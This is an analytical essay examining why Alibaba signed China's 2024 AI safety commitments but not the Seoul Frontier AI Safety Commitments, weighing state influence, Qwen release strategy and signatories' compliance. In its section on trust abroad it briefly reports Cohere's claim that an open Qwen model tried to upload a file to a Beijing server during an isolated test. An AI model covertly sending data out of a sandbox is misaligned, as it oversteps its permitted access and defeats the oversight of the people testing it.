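According to Geopolitechs, Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo became founding members of a French-led alliance on sustainable AI at the Paris summit, alongside 35 American and European technology companies. The Seoul list was updated within days of this, but Baidu did not join it. Large Chinese companies are therefore willing to sign some foreign-sponsored initiatives, depending on the subject or the terms.

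Zhipu engages more with foreign safety efforts. It responded to a Future of Life Institute survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. DeepSeek has the same entries as Alibaba for the Seoul Commitments, the EU code, the G7 scheme, the survey and the open letter.

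### Five tests for an explanation

A good explanation of Alibaba's choice should answer five questions, some of them about other companies.

1. Why did Alibaba sign at home? A general dislike of safety pledges cannot be the reason it stayed off the Seoul list, because it accepted one in December 2024.

2. Why has it not signed abroad? The answer has to cover the whole period from May 2024 to June 2026. A late invitation or a slow legal review might account for the first few months, but not for the time since other companies joined.

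3. Why did Zhipu sign both? It joined the Seoul Commitments seven months before the Chinese pledge existed. It did so on a day when, according to The Hindu, the Chinese government was staying away from the summit's virtual leaders' session. A blanket ban on Chinese companies signing would be hard to square with this. Zhipu's business differed from Alibaba's, however, and so may its reasons.

4. Why did MiniMax and 01.AI join late? Something changed for them between May 2024 and February 2025 that did not change Alibaba's position. The launch of the Chinese Commitments is not enough by itself, because Alibaba signed those on the same terms.

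5. Why do the other large companies match Alibaba? If the reason were peculiar to Alibaba, such as the importance of Qwen's open weights, then Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent would each need a reason of their own. A shared cause is simpler. But it also has to deal with DeepSeek, a start-up that behaved like the large companies, and with 01.AI, which MLex describes as a specialist in open-source models and which signed anyway.

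### How much 17 companies can prove

All the Chinese companies on the Seoul list are start-ups. Concordia AI names four start-ups building large language models among the 17 signatories of China's commitments: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Three of these four also signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the other 13 companies did. If the three Seoul signatories had been picked at random from the 17, the chance that all three would be among these four start-ups would be about 1 in 170 (4 of 680 possible combinations).

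That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence. It depends on singling out start-ups, a grouping suggested by the pattern itself. It also depends on the three signatures being independent, but MiniMax and 01.AI appeared in the same update and may have responded to the same approach. Several of the other 13 companies do not build frontier models, so they were unlikely to sign.

Even if the pattern is real, it does not identify the cause. The start-ups were smaller, newer and less well known abroad than Alibaba, and they had fewer other businesses to protect. Any of these could have made signing more attractive or less risky, and three signatories are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The organisers may also have concentrated on start-ups, in which case the pattern partly reflects whom they asked. Records of which companies Britain and South Korea approached, and how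 each replied, would be better evidence than further comparison of the two lists.

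## Did the Chinese state steer Alibaba's choice?

The Chinese government could have steered Alibaba in two ways. It could have told the company not to sign the Seoul Commitments, or it could have given it reasons to sign at home and no encouragement to sign abroad. There is no known evidence of an order, and three Chinese start-ups did sign the Seoul Commitments. There is better evidence for the milder influence, but that influence explains why Alibaba signed the Chinese pledge more than why it never signed the Seoul one.

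### What each version assumes

A government order would explain Alibaba's absence only if some part of the government objected to the Seoul Commitments, told Alibaba so, and kept objecting until at least June 2026. Officials would also need to have exempted Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI or failed to stop them from signing.

The milder version requires only that Alibaba expected to gain something at home by signing the Chinese Commitments, such as goodwill among officials it deals with on other matters, and saw no sign that those officials wanted it to sign the Seoul Commitments. A cautious company might then sign only the Chinese ones.

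This second version is hard to disprove, because a lack of encouragement leaves no documents and a company that avoided the Seoul commitments for purely commercial reasons would look the same from outside.

### What China's government did at Seoul

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but none of the statements that governments issued in Seoul six months later. On the first day, 21 May 2024, national leaders met by video, and ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China did not take part because the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting on the second day.

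China did attend that meeting. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments among the main participants, and all but China adopted the ministerial statement. The Independent reported that the thresholds planned in the statement could cover AI that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons or evades human oversight. That made the statement the government text closest to the central promise of the Seoul Commitments.

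China's abstention from the ministers' statement would have given a company watching for official signals little encouragement to sign the companies' pledge. But the pledge came out a day before the statement, so the abstention could have influenced Alibaba only if the company had heard about it in advance.

China signed the final statement of the Paris summit, but Alibaba still did not sign the Seoul Commitments. This suggests that Alibaba does not simply follow its government's lead, but it is only limited evidence because signing the Paris statement did not amount to endorsing the Seoul Commitments.

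### The start-ups that signed anyway

Zhipu's signing of the Seoul commitments is the main evidence against a general ban on Chinese companies joining them. The state-owned China Daily reported the signing, and it would be unlikely to publicise a breach of official instructions.

MiniMax does not seem to have suffered for signing either. Its staff later contributed to a report on AI safety for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. CAICT, the institute behind the Chinese pledge, contributed to the same report.

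Chinese institutions close to the government have also endorsed risk thresholds. Singer and colleagues show that CnAISDA, in a document for its launch in Paris, called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. If officials objected to the Seoul Commitments, they probably did not object to thresholds as such, but they might have disliked a pledge that foreign governments had drafted.

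A narrower order, addressed only to the largest companies, would fit the list of signatories better. Officials might have seen little harm in a start-up's promise but worried about one from a company whose models people use around the world. But they would also have had to accept signatures from companies in which Alibaba was a major investor. *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Alibaba led a $600 million funding round for MiniMax less than three months before the Seoul summit. There is also no evidence for the narrower order apart from the list of signatories it is meant to explain.

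### Is Alibaba more exposed than a start-up?

Alibaba may not have needed an order to stay out of the Seoul commitments, because Chinese authorities had recently acted against it. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominant position in online shopping. A company with that history might avoid signing anything sponsored by foreign governments unless it knew that its own government approved.

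It also needs regulators' goodwill in more lines of business than a start-up that mainly develops AI models.

But start-ups are exposed to state pressure too. Chinese providers of generative AI must pass security reviews before they can register their services. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a draft standard from October 2023 would have required them to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, with 96% passing, and to ask the model 1,000 test questions, with 90% of the answers passing. A start-up that failed to register its only product could lose its whole business, whereas Alibaba would still have its shopping platforms. Zhipu signed in Seoul, so it evidently did not think that doing so would put its registration at risk.

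The timing also gives the exposure argument little support. In August 2024 the market regulator announced that Alibaba had completed the three years of corrective measures that followed the fine. If fear of regulators kept Alibaba from signing the Seoul commitments in May 2024, that fear should have eased by February 2025, when two more start-ups joined. Alibaba did not sign then or in the next 16 months, though a company may remain cautious long after a case is closed.

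The exposure argument fits other companies only partly. Tencent, also a large platform company, has not signed, which is consistent with the argument. But DeepSeek has not signed either, and it has no comparable history with regulators. Baidu's membership of the French-led alliance on sustainable AI is only weak evidence against the argument, because sustainability is a less sensitive subject than limits on frontier models.

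Direct evidence of state influence would have to come from inside the companies or the government. One example would be a record of Alibaba asking MIIT or the CAC for advice before deciding, especially if the start-ups had not felt the need to ask. Another would be interviews in which staff at several large companies independently described the same worry. From outside, the clearest sign would be several large companies signing the Seoul Commitments soon after a senior Chinese official praised them. A letter from Alibaba to the organisers objecting to particular terms would be evidence against state influence.

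### How the industry alliance reaches companies

The argument that the state drew Alibaba towards the domestic pledge rests on the AIIA's place in Chinese rule-making. According to Concordia AI, the alliance began in 2017 under the direction of four government departments: MIIT, the CAC, the science ministry and the economic planning agency. Its chairs and vice-chairs include leading technology companies. AI regulators and the companies they regulate therefore already meet through the alliance.

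In September 2023 CAICT had the AIIA set up a committee on AI safety and security. Part of the committee's job is to pass the industry's views to policymakers. At the time, Concordia AI observed that Chinese companies preferred general statements on ethics to the more specific promises American developers were making. It suggested that the AIIA could become the place where Chinese companies agreed on common commitments, which happened 14 months later.

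The AIIA's earlier work preceded binding rules. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer considers this work the foundation of the regulations China introduced in 2021 on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, and in 2022 on deepfakes.

A company that knew this history would have had good reason to take the Chinese Commitments seriously. Their wording might reappear in a regulation, and signatories could hope to influence it while it was still voluntary. The Seoul Commitments gave Alibaba no such chance to shape the rules of its home market. Companies had reason to expect more Chinese rules when the Chinese Commitments appeared in December 2024, because the Communist Party's leadership had set the goal of an AI safety supervision and regulation system that July. Refusing to sign would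 also have been conspicuous, because direct competitors such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei signed.

There are only two precedents, and the government might have regulated algorithms and deepfakes in much the same way without the AIIA. Little regulation seems to have followed the 2024 pledge so far. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as mainly a policy signal, with no new binding duties for developers. Still, Alibaba had reason to sign even if it was unsure that regulation would follow, because the pledge had few firm requirements and being on good terms with CAICT was useful anyway.

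This accounts well for Alibaba's signature in December 2024, but not for its absence from the Seoul list. A company can please CAICT and also sign abroad, as MiniMax and 01.AI did.

### Home first, then abroad

Singer describes a pattern in which a domestic version of an idea comes before an international one, which suggests that the order might matter. He reasons that policy ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. On this view, the Chinese Commitments made wider Chinese participation in the Seoul pledge more likely.

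Singer's example is the Bletchley summit. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control, for developing countries to have a greater say, and for talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. Two weeks later, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui cited the initiative in his speech at Bletchley, and China signed the summit's declaration. Singer notes that China treats the initiative and the declaration as complementary and often praises the Bletchley process.

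The comparison with Alibaba has two weaknesses. Xi's initiative was addressed to other countries, so it was more China's own proposal for global rules than a domestic trial of the Bletchley Declaration. It also shows how a government prepares to sign an agreement, and companies don't have to follow the same sequence. Zhipu, for example, signed in Seoul before there was a Chinese pledge.

MiniMax and 01.AI fit the pattern, but Alibaba had still not joined the Seoul list a year and a half after signing at home. The domestic pledge may work as a substitute for the foreign one instead of a step towards it. Singer and colleagues point out that the domestic pledge brings foreign ideas about safety frameworks into China by appealing to the country's own interests. Officials and companies then need the foreign one less. For Alibaba, this reading fits the record so far better than Singer's more hopeful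 one.

### Where Alibaba takes part

Alibaba takes part in international discussions of AI safety, mostly in forums that Chinese institutions lead. It was one of six organisations that initiated the World Internet Conference as an international body in July 2022, according to China Daily's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The others included Tencent, two Chinese internet agencies and the GSMA, a worldwide association of mobile network operators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* calls the conference China's highest-profile forum on governing cyberspace.

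In 2025 the conference published Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It lists Wang Xingguang and Zhang Rong of Alibaba Cloud among its contributors. The report warns of misuse, loss of human control and threats to human survival, and proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. Its survey of progress cites both the Seoul Commitments and the AIIA's pledge and does not treat them as rivals.

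The report's list of contributors includes everyone who supplied material or comments, so the two Alibaba employees may have had little influence on the recommendations. But their participation does show that the company was willing to be associated with a document about catastrophic risk, so the topic alone probably did not keep Alibaba from signing the Seoul commitments.

Alibaba probably did not attend the Seoul summit. It was on the UK government's list for Bletchley but not on the official list for Seoul, and other accounts of the Seoul summit do not mention it. Japan's ministry names ten companies at the ministers' session, including Tencent but not Alibaba, though its list ends in "etc." The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* names only eight and omits Tencent too, so Alibaba's absence from that list is weak evidence. Since Alibaba did attend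 Bletchley, a standing rule against taking part in British-led events is unlikely.

### The paper with Tsinghua University

*Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach* (全球人工智能治理与中国方案; Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to a public statement of Alibaba's views on who should set global AI rules. Alibaba and Tsinghua University published it jointly as a consultation draft in the summer of 2024, a few months after the Seoul summit. Two of its four authors worked for Alibaba. The other two were from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose head, Xue Lan, advises China's cabinet.

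The paper argues that the United Nations should come first in AI governance. It says that AI affects everyone, so all countries should have an equal part in governing it, and developing countries need more of a voice. It proposes an open forum and governance mechanism under the UN, where different groups can take part, and calls this the "basis and precondition" (基础与前提) for bilateral talks and other cooperation. It also suggests a scientific panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel.

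Taken literally, this counts against signing in Seoul, where two governments had launched a pledge outside the UN before any such consensus existed, but the paper does not draw that conclusion. It credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with making governments more aware of how urgent AI safety is, and never mentions the companies' pledge. It also calls for countries to make their governance frameworks work together and to recognise one another's test results, which would be easier if developers had made similar promises.

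Their caution about regulation may be more relevant. They warn that excitement about new technology can lead governments to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived and regulate too early. On "red lines" for AI, such as a system starting to deceive people, they argue that science must advance before anyone can settle what the lines should be or how to enforce them. They conclude that failing to develop is the greatest risk. Someone with these views would hesitate to promise in 2024 to stop developing a model once it crossed a threshold, whatever the government thought.

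The paper is therefore consistent with both state influence and Alibaba's own judgement. It cites Xi's initiative for several of its main points, and its preference for the UN is official Chinese policy. Alibaba may have adopted that position to please the government, or because the company itself did not want foreign governments setting its rules. The paper does not show which, and it is not presented as an explanation of why Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments.

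### Complaints that China is shut out

Some Chinese participants in the summits believed Western governments were building a system without them. After the Paris summit, the newsletter Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese delegation believed the United States had long tried to isolate China from global AI governance. It described the network of AI safety institutes under President Biden as an attempt to standardise model testing within the West and so set de facto rules that excluded China. By then, the American and British institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

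The complaint has some basis. Ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit to form a network of their safety institutes, and China was not among them. Chinese officials were also left out of a meeting on safety risks at Bletchley, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Zeng and colleagues objected more generally that technology blockades and export controls were making countries less willing to cooperate.

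China's government had no seat in the network of institutes that might judge whether companies kept the summit's promises, so a Chinese company could reasonably have asked why it should make them. That reason is weaker because the organisers of the Seoul Commitments sought out Chinese companies. Britain also stayed in contact with China. Its AI safety institute had approached Chinese organisations, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Resentment over the institutes may help explain why Beijing gave the Seoul pledge little support, but there is no sign that it led officials to forbid signing.

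### Official policy in 2026

Chinese officials now speak more openly about severe AI risks than they did when Alibaba first had to choose. In September 2026 TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI reported the same month that the regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and about AI's use in biology. The framework is national guidance, whereas the Seoul pledge requires each company to have its own safety framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the framework's second version as non-binding but said it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

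Relations with the United States have moved in the same direction. President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments began a dialogue on AI that month. A Chinese academic assessment (Fudan University, 2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more practical framework for strategic talks. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, concern about the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped put safety back on the agenda. By mid-October Xi and Trump had held another summit, and Concordia AI was asking what would come next for the talks.

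These changes cannot explain what Alibaba did in 2024 or 2025, but they probably make signing the Seoul commitments politically easier now. A promise to watch for loss of control over AI is less awkward when China's regulator has named it as a danger, and a Chinese company is less likely to look disloyal for joining a foreign safety pledge while China's president is discussing AI with the American president.

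They also make signing the Seoul commitments less necessary. Alibaba can point to a national framework and the Chinese Commitments as evidence that it takes risk seriously, while the two governments discuss the most dangerous cases directly. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives companies another international venue that Beijing supports. In October 2026, China introduced export controls on AI. Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases, but a Chinese company that makes promises abroad about releasing its models now has to take these controls into account.

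The second effect is likely to be stronger unless Chinese officials endorse the Seoul Commitments by name. When officials approve of AI safety only in general terms, Alibaba can show goodwill in many ways, and most of them would do more for its relationship with Chinese regulators than being listed as a signatory on a British government website.

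## Did Alibaba's business give it reasons not to sign?

Alibaba's business gave it little reason to sign the Seoul Commitments. It is less clear that it gave the company a strong reason to refuse. The commercial argument for refusing runs like this:

1. Alibaba gains by releasing capable models quickly, often with open weights.
2. The Seoul Commitments could oblige it to hold one of those models back.
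3. Alibaba does not need the pledge to make its models known or trusted.
4. Signing would therefore cost Alibaba more than it returned.

If signing offered Alibaba almost nothing, even a slight inconvenience to its business would be enough to deter it. But if the inconvenience was that slight, business interest is hardly a separate explanation from weak incentives to sign.

### Which Qwen models Alibaba has opened

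Alibaba released Qwen2, a new generation of models, 17 days after Britain and South Korea announced the pledge, and Qwen2.5 followed in September. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief on Chinese open models, reports that Alibaba put restrictive licences on some sizes of Qwen2.5. In April 2025 it released Qwen3, including the flagship model with 235 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, an Alibaba Cloud vice-president, was still describing Qwen as open at every size and in every medium, according to China Daily (*Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025).

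Sources disagree about when Alibaba began to keep its best models closed, though its releases mostly settle the question. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the change to late 2025. Stan presents the closed Qwen4-Max of November 2026 as a departure from earlier flagship models.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | Open |
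| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Open, with restrictive licences on some sizes |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | April 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | By mid-2026 | Closed, though two smaller Qwen3.6 models are open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mid-2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

Alibaba calls its top tier of models "Max". When it launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, it promised to release the weights the following week, which would be a first for a Max model (于, 2026, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*). *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that it did so late on 12 August. All the earlier Max models must therefore have been closed, so Stan's contrast holds only for Qwen4-Max's immediate predecessor. Late 2025 is the better date for the change, but Alibaba reversed it in August 2026 and reversed it again three months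 later.

Alibaba still gives away most of its models below the top tier. It plans to openly release a set of smaller models that use the same technology as Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026).

The claim that Alibaba gains from fast releases is well supported, since it launched three Max models in little more than six months. The claim about open weights is only partly true of its best models, which matter most here because the Seoul Commitments cover only frontier AI. As long as its top models are closed, Alibaba can argue that the commitments don't cover its open ones. If open weights were the main obstacle to signing, that obstacle was smallest between late 2025 and July 2026. Alibaba had still not signed by June 2026, although it may not have reconsidered the question.

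### How free models bring in cloud customers

Open Qwen models are free, but running a large one or serving many users takes a lot of computing power, which Alibaba rents out. It also sells access to hosted versions of its models, so developers don't have to run the models themselves. The paid version of Qwen3.8-Max, for example, is the open model with extra features for commercial use.

Meinhardt and colleagues call this indirect monetisation, in which the free model attracts users whom the company hopes to steer towards paid services. Their example is Singapore's national AI programme, which chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model and may thereby bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, makes the same connection in remarks quoted in The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*,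 saying that stronger models make the company's other offerings more attractive to customers.

The accounts fit this description. In the quarter to September 2026, Alibaba's cloud and computing division took in 61 billion yuan, 53% more than a year earlier, while the division that develops Qwen and its apps took in 4.4 billion, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the Qwen division lost 13.9 billion yuan that quarter on the company's own measure of operating profit, and the cloud division earned 5.6 billion. The cloud division's profit covered only about 40% of the loss, so for now the shopping business, which earned 39.7 billion, is paying for much of Qwen.

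It is much harder to say how many cloud customers came because of an open model. Qwen is widely used, with 151,448 models derived from it on Hugging Face, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to China Daily. But anyone who downloads Qwen can run it on a competitor's servers and pay Alibaba nothing. Alibaba also has other ways to attract customers in China, where it had 38.1% of the AI cloud market in 2025, the largest share of any company. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter. That is about 29% of the cloud division's revenue, and some of it presumably comes from customers who never used an open Qwen model. Meinhardt and colleagues are uncertain whether such strategies are viable in the long term.

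The DeepLearning.AI article interprets the closed flagships as a sign that Alibaba now wants revenue from its best models more than wide adoption. Alibaba's prices suggest that it still wants both. Outside China, it charged $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It charges less, $1.50, for Qwen4-Max, which nobody can download and run elsewhere.

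Delay is expensive for a business like this, whether the weights are open or closed. Alibaba has lately replaced its flagship Qwen model about every three months, so a safety review that held a model back for six weeks would take away almost half its time as the flagship.

### Would signing have cost Alibaba much?

A company that signs the Seoul commitments agrees to withhold a model only if safeguards cannot bring a severe risk below a threshold the company has set itself. How much this would restrict Alibaba depends on how likely its models are to reach such a threshold and how strictly it would set one.

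Other developers of open models did not find the commitments too burdensome to sign. Meta, which makes the Llama models, and the French company Mistral both signed on the first day. Zhipu is an even closer comparison. It released GLM-4 on 5 June 2024, two weeks after signing and two days before Alibaba released Qwen2, so having a big launch planned for the following month evidently did not stop it from signing.

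Signing the Seoul commitments also didn't stop Zhipu and Mistral from releasing strong open models later. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a December 2025 ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 led the open models with 1,442, while Mistral Large 3 scored 1,429 and Alibaba's best open model scored 1,427. These votes measure how much people like a model's answers, not how dangerous the model is, but they show that both signatories were releasing open models about as capable as Alibaba's Qwen.

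One objection to this evidence is that signing may have been only a small burden for Zhipu because it did not do what it had promised. None of the Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by the deadline. A company that expected to keep its promises, or expected others to hold it to them, would have seen signing as a greater burden. Alibaba could have been such a company, though it has published nothing to that effect.

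Baidu also counts against the open-weights explanation. It kept its models closed until June 2025, and its chief executive was one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models. It therefore had no open flagship model to protect in May 2024, or in February 2025 when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the signatories, but like Alibaba, it did not sign. Together, the cases suggest that open weights had little to do with who signed.

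Alibaba might still have had more at stake than the Western companies that signed. According to a Hugging Face report cited by China Daily, the largest open models from Chinese laboratories in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, depending on the month, while the largest American ones had fewer than 130 billion in most months. Size is a poor guide to danger, but a company that releases an open model as large as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, gives away more than most signatories do.

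The promise has also become more demanding as models have improved. In May 2024 a developer could reasonably expect its next open model to fall far below a threshold for severe risk. By November 2026 Alibaba was adding safety training to Qwen4-Max to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so it evidently no longer considered them remote. How much the Seoul promise demands is therefore a better reason for Alibaba to stay out now than it was in May 2024.

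The day-to-day cost of complying with the Seoul commitments can't have mattered much to Alibaba. It spent 67.7 billion yuan on capital investment in the June quarter alone, and the Chinese Commitments already require some of the same testing. Setting public thresholds and answering for them takes few staff, but executives may well dislike doing so more than spending money.

### Does a large company need the pledge?

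Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung signed in Seoul, though they were already famous and didn't need the publicity. Like Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and offer AI models to the customers who rent it. So neither fame nor a large cloud business is enough to explain why a company wouldn't sign.

Amazon and Microsoft had already signed the White House pledge, so much of the Seoul text was not new to them, and Samsung's own government was one of the hosts. Being missing from the list would probably have been awkward for any of the three, while Alibaba was under no comparable pressure at home. The three companies' positions suggest, but do not prove, that the risks of refusing mattered more to large companies than the benefits of signing.

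The claim that Alibaba did not need recognition also fits 2026 better than 2024. Alibaba was famous as a shopping company long before Seoul, but Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face only in September 2025. In May 2024 Alibaba still had to build a reputation for its models, but signing was not the only way to do that. Meinhardt and colleagues note that releasing models openly is an important way for researchers at Chinese laboratories to gain credibility in the global AI community. Developers who can download and try a model have little need of a pledge to judge how good it is.

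Using Qwen does not require trusting Alibaba, and someone may run it on a disconnected machine because they don't trust the company. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Such an accusation can harm a company that sells to foreign businesses. Alibaba could use more trust abroad, but signing the Seoul Commitments would not be a very good way to get it, because they mainly address catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Cohere would not have learned from a signature where the file was going or why.

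### What Zhipu had to gain

Zhipu was in a weaker commercial position than Alibaba. It began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University and had no shopping platform to pay for its models. Meinhardt and colleagues list state entities among its backers and report that it still had no cloud of its own in December 2025. By then, investors valued it at about $5.6 billion and it was planning to list its shares.

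In May 2024, Zhipu was a young company that depended on outside money and had to persuade customers to pay for models that few people outside China had heard of. The Seoul announcement put its name beside those of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for free. That exposure would appeal to a start-up but mean little to Alibaba. This reading is based on Zhipu's position and later events, not on any reason Zhipu gave for signing.

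The same reasoning helps explain why DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also funds it, so it did not need to impress investors. Moonshot is an exception. It relied on outside investors, who valued it at about $4 billion by December 2025, but it has not signed. A need for recognition probably made signing more likely, but it did not lead every start-up to sign.

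### Alibaba in the United States

Alibaba depends on American goodwill more than most Chinese AI companies do. Its shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and it sells cloud services and access to Qwen abroad. It names HP and AstraZeneca as clients in its marketing.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", called the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. The update added 65 entities, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Baidu was among them, and Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The direct effects are fairly narrow. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's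 American shares fell by only 1% that day.

Alibaba treated the listing as serious. On 23 June it sued the Pentagon in a federal court in California, calling the decision "arbitrary and capricious" and saying that it had already lost business partners (Cabili, *Alibaba sues the Pentagon*, 2026). It also complained that the label was restricting its access to American capital (The Next Web, *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list*, 2026). In July the judge ordered the Pentagon not to apply one rule attached to the list to Alibaba while she considered the matter. The rule had in effect made lobbyists choose between listed Chinese companies and American defence contractors (Fortune, 2026).

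None of this can explain why Alibaba stayed off the Seoul list in 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon briefly published an earlier version of the update in February 2026 before withdrawing it, but that was a year after MiniMax and 01.AI had signed. At most, the dispute could have affected whether Alibaba reconsidered.

Signing probably would not have helped Alibaba in Washington. The Pentagon accuses the company of ties to China's armed forces, and a promise to test models for severe risks does not address that accusation. The pledge is also a British and South Korean government initiative, and those governments have no say over an American military list. The United States imposed sanctions on Zhipu even though it had signed.

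Signing might have carried some risk for Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. If it published a threshold and then released a model that crossed it, investors and officials could cite the document against it. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also trade in New York and accepted that risk, but American officials already suspect Alibaba and would probably judge any lapse more harshly. Signing might also have carried a risk in China if it looked like an attempt to placate the West during a dispute with the Pentagon, though that is speculation.

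The pledge would be more useful with customers in places such as Singapore, where a buyer who likes Qwen may have to justify the choice to a cautious manager. A published safety framework would help that buyer. But Alibaba could publish one without signing the Seoul commitments, and the buyer would probably care more about the framework's contents than about whether Alibaba had signed.

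## Did the Seoul Commitments offer too little reward or penalty?

A company that signed the Seoul Commitments might have hoped for a better reputation, access to foreign markets, goodwill from regulators or a say in future rules. Signing seems to have brought Chinese companies very little of any of these, and Alibaba has lost almost nothing by staying out. That helps explain why Alibaba has not joined since, but Zhipu faced much the same incentives and signed.

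### Who published a safety framework

The pledge's most easily checked promise was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and many signatories broke it. The Midas Project (2025), an American nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 signatories after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the totals as six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. The best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague even in published frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

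The grades are one nonprofit's opinion, but a count of published frameworks gives a similar result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and its December 2025 version still counted 12. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, which matches the number that had at least partly met the pledge. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents by the evaluation group METR, also names the signatories that had published nothing suitable.

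| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting only one of the two | Amazon, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Framework with neither | Cohere |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

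Only six of the 20 signatories had therefore put both halves of the Seoul promise to halt into a framework.

The companies that missed the deadline seem to have suffered only bad publicity. The pledge has no procedure for removing a signatory, and the British government has not removed any. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling Mistral to publish a framework, and it gave the company the lowest score of the nine developers it graded. Yet France had invited Mistral, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, to meet the G7 leaders at their summit in June, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). France would naturally favour a French company, but the missing framework evidently didn't prevent the invitation.

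The Future of Life Institute found that four companies that did publish frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement. The four companies still hold the top four places in the institute's ranking. If Alibaba signed now, it would be accepting in full a promise that the leading signatories have been weakening.

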